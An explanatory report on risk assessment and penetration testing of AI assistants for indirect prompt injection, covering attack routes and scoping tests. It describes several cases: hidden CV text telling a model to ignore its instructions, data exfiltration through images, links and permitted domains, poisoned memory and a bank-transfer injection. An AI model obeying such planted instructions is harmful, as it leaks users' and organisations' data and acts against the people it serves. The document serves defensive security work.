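# Security Risk Assessment and Penetration Testing of AI Assistants for Indirect Prompt Injection

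## What indirect prompt injection is and why ordinary tests miss it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the software later reads. If the attack works, the model follows those instructions with the same access as the user it is working for.

An AI assistant is a product that answers requests using an organisation's data and often acts through other software. A tool call is a request by the model for other software to do something, such as send an email or query a database. An agent is an assistant that chooses and carries out several steps by itself, using tools. An attack enters through an untrusted source, which is any content reaching the model that an outsider can write or alter. A sink is an action or output through which a hijacked assistant does harm. An ordinary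 email assistant has both, because its inbox is an untrusted source and its ability to send mail is a sink.

### One stream of text

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software sends the model the developer's standing instructions on the assistant's purpose and behaviour, followed by the employee's request. The model responds with a tool call to the mail system, and the software runs it and adds the messages to the model's input. Many assistants also use retrieval, which finds stored documents relevant to the request and adds them to the input. Earlier replies are included too. A chat window shows all this as separate turns, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what the model receives as "a single, continuous stream of text", so a stranger's email is in the same string as the developer's rules.

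Developers do label the parts of the string, using role tags to mark system instructions, user messages, tool results and so on. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks these roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one, so it should ignore a malicious command inside a tool result.

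But the model has to learn this ranking, and nothing outside the model enforces it. OpenAI trains the model on conversations in which two instructions conflict, and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. On one internal test of conflicts between system and user instructions, this training raised a small model's score from 0.84 to 0.95. That is a real gain, but it is still less reliable than a security control such as a file permission needs to be.

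Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to models judging the role of a text largely by how it sounds. They measured this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state to detect which role it assigns to a piece of text. When a command in a web page sounded like a user, the probes showed the model assigning it the user role, whatever its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most strongly. They ran these experiments on models from 2025, and they judge that newer ones have improved only somewhat.

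### The CV with hidden text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's tool tells a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate has added hidden text, perhaps white on a white background, that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter can't see this text, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV. If the model obeys, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

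In direct prompt injection, the assistant's own user types the attack, but here the candidate never logged in to the tool. A recruiter who tried to coax the tool into revealing its developer's instructions would be making a direct attack on their own session. In the indirect case, the recruiter is the victim, and the candidate can use whatever capabilities the recruiter's tool has.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. The programmer Simon Willison saw that companies were building products the same way, by joining their own instructions to whatever text came in. He proposed calling the exploit prompt injection, a name older than most of the products it now applies to, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which also includes Goodside's examples. Within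 days, people were hijacking a recruitment company's Twitter bot by tweeting instructions at it.

The next year, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker needs no access to the assistant's interface, only a place to leave text where the assistant will find it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Some of the delivery routes they listed are passive, such as a web page that a search returns or a file in a public code repository. Email is an active route, since the attacker sends the text straight to the target. Other routes rely on the user, who might copy a passage from the attacker's website and paste it into the assistant. The possible harms included stolen data, fraud, false summaries and an assistant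 that stops working.

They also foresaw a worm, in which an assistant that reads and sends email could carry an attacker's instructions from one inbox to the next. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy described a similar attack in Microsoft Word, where hidden instructions in a source document could lead Copilot to copy them into the new document it was helping to write. Microsoft had 144 days' notice, but according to Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, there was still no fix covering the whole class of attack.

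### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security testers who first encounter prompt injection tend to think of SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web software. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A vulnerable website builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a field such as a username box. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then get the database to run it, and may be able to read or delete all the data.

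SQL injection has a complete remedy, the parameterised query. The developer writes the query with a blank in it and passes the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats that text as a value, whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped language models could separate their input in the same way, with instructions in one slot and data in another. A reader, Niel Thiart, replied that one version of GPT-3 already had two such slots and was still open to attack through the data slot. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to having "no idea how to reliably beat" it. By April 2023 Willison thought the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

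David C argues that this happens because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, and it handles the two differently. A language model performs a single operation, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so the CV cannot be sent through a separate channel. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data sections, or try to detect attacks, but all of these add the distinction on top of that single operation.

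David C would therefore classify prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that holds some privilege and can be tricked into using it for someone who does not. The CV tool can put people forward for interview, and a candidate who has no such power tricks it into doing so. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The organisation cannot remove the flaw, so it has to reduce the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage one could do. This is why the NCSC prefers deterministic controls, which are safeguards in ordinary code or configuration that hold whatever the model outputs. It is also why the NCSC tends to judge impact by what an attacker could do with the assistant's tools directly. A named person must accept or refuse the remaining risk, known as residual risk.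 David C says a system that cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Models have become much harder to hijack, and a line of hidden text no longer reliably takes over a leading one. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, and that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models running with "auto mode", a check that screens the agent's actions. In a separate public challenge, people sent one assistant about 6,000 emails trying to extract a secret, and all of them failed.

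These results don't answer David C's main argument, though, because they measure how often attacks succeed, and his argument is about whether anything guarantees that they fail. Willison makes the same distinction, and still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage. David C's claim is also milder than the headline suggests. He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection, which seems about right. Somebody may yet design a model with a real boundary between instructions and data, but the assistants that organisations assess today don't have one.

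### What a conventional test passes over

People mix up the names of the methods organisations use to look for security weaknesses. A risk assessment, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it, identifies the risks of operating a system, taking account of threats, weaknesses and existing or planned safeguards. A vulnerability scan automatically identifies the software on a machine and matches it against a database of known flaws. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break a system's security and show the consequences. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) explains that a penetration tester exploits a flaw to confirm it exists, while a scanner only reports that it may. Red teaming is broader, and NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack, under real-world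 conditions, that assesses the security of a whole organisation. AI researchers use the term more loosely, for almost any human effort to make a model misbehave, so a supplier who says that a product "has had red teaming" should have to explain which kind.

None of these definitions rules out indirect prompt injection. The definition in the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* includes "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", and hiding text in a CV is such a technique. Ordinary tests miss the attack because of the procedure testers routinely follow. Scarfone and colleagues describe a procedure in which a tester playing an outside attacker starts from a list of network addresses, scans them to see what responds, and attacks that. They expect such tests to exploit mostly bad settings, wrong file permissions and coding errors such as SQL injection.

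A competent tester of the CV tool might get its web address and a recruiter's login, then check whether one recruiter can open another's files, whether the search box passes SQL to the database and whether any of the software is out of date. If there is a chat box, the tester may also type some direct injections into it. These checks are worth doing, but the dishonest candidate attacks by another route, uploading a CV to a careers site, which passes it to a database that feeds the model. If the agreed scope is the recruiter's interface, the tester never submits a CV. Adding the careers site to the scope may not help much either, because the tester will be looking there for files that carry malicious code or characters that break a query, and the candidate's CV is a valid document written in ordinary English.

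Ordinary tests can also miss an attack because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same CV can fail in the morning and succeed in the afternoon. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers who find an attack on one weakness impossible to try another, which is sensible when the same input always gives the same result. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80 percent of the time. It relied on a rigged file more than on planted instructions, so it is related to prompt injection rather than an instance of it. About one run in five failed, so a tester who tried it once might have recorded a pass. Attacks that succeed less often are easier to miss. If an attack works on 2 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, a single try has a 98 percent chance of failing, but someone who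 can send fifty CVs has roughly a 64 percent chance that at least one gets through.

An attacker will also change the CV between attempts. Scanners match known patterns, and David C points out that an attack can be rephrased in endless ways to avoid a filter for known bad phrases. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human attackers almost always succeeded against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests, because the attackers kept adjusting their wording until something worked.

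Indirect prompt injection is also hard to write up in a test report. A penetration tester normally names a defect and says how to repair it. For SQL injection, the tester points to the query and tells the developer to parameterise it. It is hard to say what the equivalent advice would be for the CV tool. The code fetched the document and passed it to the model, as designed, and the tool recorded the score the model returned. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the harm in attacks on agents can come from a combination of authorised actions that are each harmless alone.

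Willison describes a case from July 2026 involving the web-reading tool in Anthropic's Claude assistant. Anthropic had restricted the tool so that an attacker could not simply have it visit an address with private data written into it, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site whose links led the assistant to spell out its user's name one letter at a time, without breaking the tool's rules. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links. The flaw was a permission that had looked harmless, so a tester hunting for coding errors would have had no reason to examine it.

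Some attacks also take effect after the test has ended. Chu describes a document that an agent reads during a routine web search and that quietly corrupts its long-term memory, changing how it behaves weeks later in an unrelated session. A tester who starts each attempt in a fresh session and finishes within a week will miss this. Published research offers testers little to borrow, because no benchmark in the 116 papers that Chu surveyed, which run to April 2026, tested for attacks that build up across sessions.

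## Listing what the assistant can read and do, and fixing the scope of the test

The tester who overlooked the CV route had no document showing that files from the careers site reach the model. Before it agrees to any test, an organisation can prevent this by listing everything its assistants read and everything they can do.

As an example, a fictional firm of 400 people has bought an AI assistant from a large supplier, which hosts it. The assistant reads incoming email, a shared drive and the web, and it can search the firm's customer records and send email. It runs when an employee asks it something, sends mail in that employee's name without asking for confirmation, and keeps no memory between sessions. The contact form on the firm's website adds whatever visitors type to the customer records.

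### Finding every assistant

The firm's security manager knows about this assistant because the firm chose it, but software vendors add others without being asked. Aker points out in *Caging Copilot* that Microsoft now includes Copilot in its Office software whether or not the customer wants it. *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026), by the German security-testing company cirosec, mentions similar features in coding tools and browsers, and warns that many organisations don't know which ones are active. Purchase records won't show a feature that came with an update, so the manager also has to check the administrator settings of the office software, the browser extensions on staff machines, the coding tools, and any outside apps that employees have allowed to read their mail.

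OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording the accountable owner and business purpose of each assistant, including pilots, along with the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. Noting who runs each part also helps. When a supplier hosts the assistant, the supplier is usually responsible for keeping customers' data separate, but the customer still decides what the assistant may access and do.

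The list goes out of date quickly. A connector (software that links an assistant to another system) may be read-only at first and gain the ability to write after an update, so OpenAI advises keeping new actions switched off until the owner has reviewed them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends periodically comparing the register of agents with those actually running and refusing access to any that aren't in it. This also tends to reveal forgotten agents, because someone complains when an agent loses access.

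### Who can write to what it reads

For each source, the manager should ask who can write to it, which matters much more than where the text is stored. Any visitor can add to the firm's customer records through its contact form, even though the records look like internal data. In 2025 Sasi Levi and Noma Security used a similar form to attack Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product. They submitted a sales enquiry containing instructions, and the agent followed the instructions when an employee later asked about the enquiry, as Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The firm's customer records are therefore both something to protect and an untrusted source. The shared drive is also an untrusted source because employees save other companies' attachments there.

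Some sources are harder to spot, especially when the assistant writes code or runs commands. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and program output printed to the screen. They ran 56 kinds of attack against agents built on 19 models. On average, 19.6 percent of attempts succeeded, with rates from 3.2 to 41.9 percent depending on the model. Several of the models were small or old, so these rates are a poor guide to current products, but the list of hiding places is still useful. Images can hide instructions too. cirosec describes work by the browser company Brave in which a browser assistant read text in a screenshot so faint that the user could hardly see it.

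An assistant's tools and memory can also carry an outsider's text. Chu describes malicious tools with instructions hidden in their descriptions, which the model reads when deciding which tool to use. In one attack Chu surveys, someone who could only send an agent ordinary queries planted entries in its memory with a 98.2 percent success rate. The firm's assistant has no memory, but if the supplier adds one, that memory becomes a fifth source of outside text, alongside email, the drive, the web and the customer records.

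### What it can do, and in whose name

The manager then lists the sinks. Some are obvious, such as sending email, deleting a file or changing a record. The less obvious ones mostly involve web addresses. If the assistant can request a page, load an image or show a link for the user to click, an attacker can have it write stolen data into the address, and the data reaches whoever runs the site. The Salesforce attack sent data out through an image. Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but one permitted domain had expired, and the researchers registered it.

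Several products have had sinks that looked like harmless features. Willison collects three:

- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, which sounds safe. But those messages could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could send data to an attacker.
- The search tool in Notion, a note-taking product, accepted a web address as a query, and an attacker could have the assistant put a client list in that address.
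- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, but one of these was Anthropic's own, and an attacker who supplied their own account key could have files uploaded to their account there.

An entry such as "web access, restricted" is too vague. The manager should list the permitted destinations and check whether an outsider could receive data at each one. The answer on the employee's screen is also a sink, because a false answer can do harm even if no data leaves.

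The next question is whose permissions the assistant uses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. cirosec often finds that developers give the assistant one general account with far too much access because passing each employee's own permissions through to every connected system is complicated. Suppose the firm's supplier did this. Each salesperson can normally open only their own customers' files, but the assistant searches with an account that can read all of them, so one successful attack email to one salesperson exposes every customer.

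The identity an assistant acts under also affects what investigators can find out later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that when a hijacked agent acts under a trusted identity, its log entries look legitimate and people take longer to notice the hijacking. The inventory should record whose name appears in the log when the assistant acts, and whether the log distinguishes the assistant's actions from the employee's.

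### Two rules for dangerous combinations

An assistant that reads hostile text can do little damage if it has no access to sensitive data and cannot take actions. Two published rules give testers a quick way to check for these conditions.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant text that instructs the assistant to fetch private data and send it through the outgoing channel. Removing any one of the three features prevents this kind of theft. Willison thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests. In that mode, injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but an attacker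 has far fewer ways to get data out.

The firm's assistant has all three features. The rule is easy to apply and identifies the risk of customer records being stolen, but it covers only theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection*. An assistant that reads strangers' email and can delete files but cannot send anything out would pass, as would the recruiter's CV tool if it only records a score.

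Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the check. It takes its name from a 2019 guideline for programmers working on the Chromium browser, who, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, may combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. For agents, Meta proposes these three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
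- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something that lasts, such as a record) or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with an invented Email-Bot much like the firm's assistant. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or require a person to check drafts to anyone other than trusted recipients. Only the last is practical for the firm. Its sales team needs an assistant that can read mail from strangers, and a trusted-sender rule would not reliably keep out strangers' text, because a colleague can forward a stranger's message.

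Soon after publication, Willison objected to Meta's diagram, which marked any two properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, for instance in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply repairs the rule, but the result now depends largely on what the assessor counts as sensitive. The CV tool might pass if B means private data, but it has all three properties and fails if B includes a system that decides who gets an interview. Ayzenberg intended the second reading, and assessors should use it.

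Memory creates another gap because the rule applies within a session. An attacker could split a delayed attack through memory, like the one Chu describes, between two sessions that each satisfy the rule, though an assessor who treats saved memory as untrusted input would catch the problem. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover lower-consequence outcomes such as misinformation in an answer. That limit is reasonable, but some misinformation, such as a false new bank account number for a supplier, may not be low-consequence.

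Requiring a person's approval may not stop a dangerous action. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests. Willison reports that only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. Anthropic was making the case for Claude Code's auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89 percent, and approving a command is a different task from reading a draft email. Still, the refusal rate is low enough that the firm should keep paths that require approval on the list and test the approval step as a safeguard.

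### From source to sink

A tester can use the rules to sort a long inventory quickly, but also needs to know which paths to try. OpenAI recommends tracing each path from untrusted text to a requested action, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. This boundary can be a deterministic control, such as a block on unknown recipients. If a path has no such boundary, untrusted text can cause harm through it.

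The table sets out the main paths for the firm.

| Source, and who can write to it | Sink | Possible harm | Boundary outside the model | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email: anyone | Email to an outside address | Customer records or private mail go to a stranger | None | First |
| Incoming email: anyone | Web request, image or link | The same data leaves inside a web address | Supplier's list of permitted addresses | First |
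| Customer records: anyone, through the contact form | Email to an outside address | One enquiry exposes other customers' records | None | First |
| Incoming email: anyone | Email to colleagues | Fraudulent requests in an employee's name, or an attack that spreads | None | Second |
| Web pages: anyone who runs or can edit one | Email to an outside address | Records leave during an ordinary research request | None | Second |
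| Shared drive: staff, who save outsiders' files | Email to an outside address | The same, from a file that looks internal | None | Second |
| Any of the four sources | Answer on the screen | An employee acts on false payment details | The employee's own judgement | Second |

The order depends on how easily an outsider can write to the source and how much happens before a person makes a decision. Anyone can send the firm an email or fill in its form, and an employee's everyday question can then trigger the attack. A web page is less direct, because the attacker has to get the assistant to visit it. This rough order is for planning the test, and a proper rating of likelihood and impact may change it.

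The firm can act on some of this before testing starts. The general account that can read every customer's file is already a fault, and no test is needed to prove it. The table also gives the firm reason to consider whether it should run the assistant at all in its present form. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and it is hard to call searching customer records while reading strangers' email low-risk or non-sensitive. Many firms will go ahead anyway, but someone senior should know that the firm is departing from the advice.

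### Fixing the scope

The scope lists which of these paths the tester will try, on which systems and under what limits. Testers write it into the rules of engagement, the document that sets out what they may do, when, and whom to call if something goes wrong.

Even competent people can agree on a scope that omits paths that need testing. Suppose the firm orders a test of "the AI assistant's chat interface, using two employee accounts". The tester spends a week typing direct injections into the chat box, finds that the assistant refuses them, and reports that it resisted prompt injection. This is accurate for the chat box, but nobody sent an email, so the three paths marked "First" are as uncertain as before. A director who reads the summary will think they were tested. Adding "and email" to the scope may not be enough, because a tester could paste a hostile message into the chat and count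 that as an email test. The pasted text would skip the mail filter and the search that selects which messages the model sees, and it would reach the model as the user's own words.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends in *AI security testing* that the tester and client agree on minimum coverage at the start and that the report list whatever the tester left out. It treats an untested route into the system as a finding in its own right. The firm could attach its table to the contract and require a result or the word "untested" against every row. OWASP also wants test documents to enter the system through the same routes as real ones, so the scope has to include a mailbox, a folder on the drive, the contact form and a web page that the tester controls.

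#### Test account or production

Testing on the live system gives the most realistic results but puts real customers at risk, so testers usually work in a separate environment with its own mailboxes and invented customers. This copy may differ from the original, for example because the supplier has released a newer model to only one of them, or because someone left web access switched off in the test version. OWASP asks for the same model versions, standing instructions, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and the tester should record each of these on the day of the test. If the firm can't build a close copy, the tester can use dedicated test accounts on the live system. The general account can read every real customer's file, so the firm first has to restrict it to invented records when it is used for those test accounts.

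The safeguards that protect real users should stay on, including any filter that screens incoming text, because the firm wants to know how the assistant behaves as deployed. A second run with the filter off can show how much the filter contributes, as long as the report lists the two sets of results separately. OWASP also recommends checking that the safeguards work in ordinary use before attacking them. Otherwise a tester can't tell a safeguard that the attack defeated from one that never worked.

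#### Permission, and the supplier's rules

The firm can give permission to test only what it controls. In many countries, breaking into a system without authorisation is a crime whatever the motive, so the tester needs written permission that names the systems, accounts and dates, from someone with the authority to give it. For the invented firm, the tester needs permission from the owners of the mail system, the shared drive and the customer records, from the supplier of the assistant, and from any other company that hosts the customer records.

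Large suppliers often publish standing rules for testing. Microsoft has one set for its cloud, office and AI products, which covers both customers and any testers they hire. It encourages people to try to break out of an AI system's boundaries, including by getting round its standing instructions, provided that they work within their own tenant (the customer's separate area of the service) or on assets they are explicitly authorised to test. It forbids access to anyone else's data, denial-of-service tests and automated testing that generates excessive traffic. GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, have their own processes, so permission to test Copilot in Office does not extend to GitHub's coding assistant. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests of Azure, its cloud-computing platform, in 2017, but says that this applies to Azure alone, so customers should be careful with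 older advice about Azure.

Two of Microsoft's prohibitions complicate tests of indirect prompt injection. The first bans using its services for phishing or other social engineering against other people. A rigged email from one test mailbox to another deceives no person, so it probably falls outside the ban. But it looks a lot like phishing to an automated monitor, and Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt attacks even when they are part of a valid test. The second prohibition forbids taking a discovered flaw further than an initial proof of concept. Getting the assistant to email out one invented customer record demonstrates the flaw, but using it to explore what else the assistant can reach would probably break the rule. If the wording is unclear, the tester should describe the planned test to the supplier and get an answer in writing before starting. A firm whose supplier publishes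 no rules has to negotiate them, preferably in the contract.

#### Protecting other people, and when to stop

The invented customer records should carry distinctive names or numbers, so the tester can recognise them wherever they appear. The firm can set the mail system to deliver the test accounts' messages only to addresses the tester owns. The tester should also restrict access to attack pages, because other people's assistants may read any left on the public internet. Ayush Paul showed his attack page only to visitors that identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude, which Willison notes made the attack harder to spot. A tester can use the same technique to keep other visitors out. The planted instructions should ask for something harmless, such as sending a marked record to a test address.

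The scope should also specify who removes the planted material after the test. Deleting a file from the shared drive may not be enough, because retrieval systems often keep their own copy of the text. OWASP recommends checking that a deleted document is also gone from the search index and any temporary store.

Finally, the rules of engagement need conditions for stopping. If a tester reaches data they have no right to see, Microsoft requires them to stop at once, report it, delete the data and mention it in any vulnerability report. The firm should also require testing to stop if a real customer's details appear in an answer, a message goes to an address outside the test, or the assistant acts on a system not named in the scope. Someone must also be able to halt the assistant whenever testing is under way. OpenAI notes that this takes two steps, because ending a task may leave its access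 credentials valid, and revoking the credentials doesn't stop work already in progress. The firm should test both steps before sending the first hostile email.

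## Rating likelihood and impact

The firm's table put its paths in a rough order for testing. A risk assessment must also rate how much harm each path could do and how likely an attack on it is. The firm needs these ratings before the test to decide whether staff may keep using the assistant in the meantime and which faults to fix without waiting for results.

### Impact: assume the attacker holds the tools

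According to David C, the impact of an injection on an assistant that can call tools is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. The assessor disregards the model itself, including its training, standing instructions and record of refusing attacks.

On the mailbox path, the security manager therefore imagines a stranger who can search the customer records, send email in an employee's name and open web addresses. The general account can read every file, so the stranger could copy every customer's details. They could also email customers from an employee's address and ask them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. An assessor who starts from the product's purpose can easily miss this. If they think of the assistant only as a tool that summarises email and looks up customers, they may picture nothing worse than a bad summary and rate the impact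 as low.

The rule gives an upper limit. A person who hides instructions in an email can't see what the tools return unless the data gets out. David C also expects attackers to need several tries, which may show up in the logs as failed tool calls. These difficulties belong only in the likelihood rating, because they make a successful attack less likely but no less damaging.

Some worst cases are hard to compare. OWASP suggests that testers rank findings about agents by how much the agent does without a person, whether the effect lasts beyond the session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. Assessors can also use these criteria before a test. The mailbox path is high-risk on two of them, because the firm's assistant sends mail without asking and nobody can recall a customer list once it has left. It may also be high-risk for spread, because colleagues' assistants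 will read any mail the assistant sends them.

The impact rating doesn't depend on the model, so the firm can lower it only by reducing what the tools can do. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth similarly told the security firm ReversingLabs that a breach shrinks to "a log entry" when the hijacked agent can access only a single record. The firm could partly limit access by replacing the general account with each employee's own permissions, which would reduce the worst case from every customer to one salesperson's customers.

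David C also describes a stricter principle, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger isn't allowed to search the firm's customer records, so the assistant wouldn't be either while reading a stranger's email. This would remove most of the worst case. It would also prevent the assistant from using a customer's history to answer that customer's email for the sales team, which is probably what the firm bought it to do.

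### Likelihood: ask how easily someone can plant the text

Assessors should always assume that attackers know the attacks, according to OWASP's AI Exchange, the project behind the testing guide. The likelihood of direct injection is therefore high wherever an attacker can type into the assistant. The likelihood of indirect injection depends on whether the attacker can find and gain access to a route for altering the data unnoticed before it reaches the model.

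This rule gives the firm's mailbox and contact form the highest ratings. The shared drive and the web get lower ratings because an employee or the assistant has to fetch the text first. The form is slightly harder to exploit than the mailbox because the attacker has to guess that enquiries end up in records the assistant searches.

Planting an injection can be very cheap. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test for Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02, the same amount a criminal would have paid, and put instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and the attack could make it deliver a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection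 for AI agents.

Attackers can also avoid notice without much difficulty. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 87 percent of the instructions planted on websites were invisible to people viewing the pages. Even visible instructions may go unnoticed, because an employee who asks for a summary of the morning's email may never open the messages.

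According to OWASP, an assistant's resistance to reworded versions of an attack mainly deters people who make no effort, so it should do little to lower the rating where the harm is severe. OWASP says an alert can lower the risk if someone responds in time. At the firm, a customer list can be sent out in seconds, so an alert read the next morning would be too late. OWASP also warns against dismissing a rare but severe outcome because few people have observed it.

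This rule is weak because it measures opportunity but not motive. Almost every company's inbox accepts email from strangers, so almost every email assistant gets a high rating, whether criminals target such assistants daily or hardly ever. To tell those situations apart, the manager needs evidence of how often attacks happen.

### What the OWASP ranking can support

The evidence people cite most readily is a ranking from a different OWASP project. In August 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software built on large language models. Prompt injection, both direct and indirect, ranked first for the third year running. The method behind the list doesn't support using this ranking in a risk assessment as proof of high likelihood.

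Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of these had enough detail to classify. The project gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, because it did not want a single noisy year of data to override the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incidents alone, so its first place mostly reflects practitioners' opinion.

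According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Another possible explanation is that practitioners overrate the danger. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Patel accepts OWASP's explanation, but the same distinction could support the view that practitioners overrate injection. Misinformation, meaning wrong answers that people or software act on, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. If the incidents are the better guide, a firm with a fixed budget might do more good by checking its assistant's ordinary mistakes.

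The defence effect is plausible but hard to test. Because OWASP attributes the low count to defenders' work, either a high or a low count could support the view that injection is dangerous. Testing the explanation would require knowing how many attacks the defences had blocked, or comparing well-defended organisations with careless ones. The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's view, in the same interview, that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Tight permissions could be providing the protection instead, but there is little sign that most firms have their permissions under control. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an assistant more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity notes in the project's announcement that the vote and the incidents agree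 most clearly on this risk.

Attacks could easily be missing from the incident record, which weakens the case that injection is overrated. Vulnerability databases mainly list reported product flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and a theft through one company's own assistant may never get an entry. Some victims won't know they were attacked, because a hijacked assistant's log entries can look legitimate.

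The firm can't tell from the count which explanation is right, but either way it should cut the assistant's permissions first, because that limits the damage from both planted instructions and honest mistakes.

### Planted text on the open web

Researchers can count planted instructions on public websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 data in Common Crawl, a public web archive, for nearly 4,000 known phrases. They reviewed the matches to exclude pages that only discussed prompt injection, and found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

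Few of them resembled the attack the firm is worried about. Khodayari and colleagues used two other search services to raise the total to 15,387. The website's own operator had usually planted the text. More than half of the instructions were meant to make an AI system produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material or to expose bots. About 48 promoted a job candidate, much like the dishonest CV. Only 13 were meant to take data, and 9 of those targeted only the system's standing instructions.

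Google searched the same archive for its post *AI threats in the wild* (2026) and found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. It saw a few unsophisticated attempts at data theft and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. But the number of malicious instructions rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be dozens or thousands. At that rate the number would triple in a year, though three months is a short period to project from.

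Both searches give minimum figures because they relied on known wording, skipped sites that require a login, and did not cover email. A site's operator can also show planted text only to chosen AI agents, as Ayush Paul did. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised instructions that a search for standard phrases could miss.

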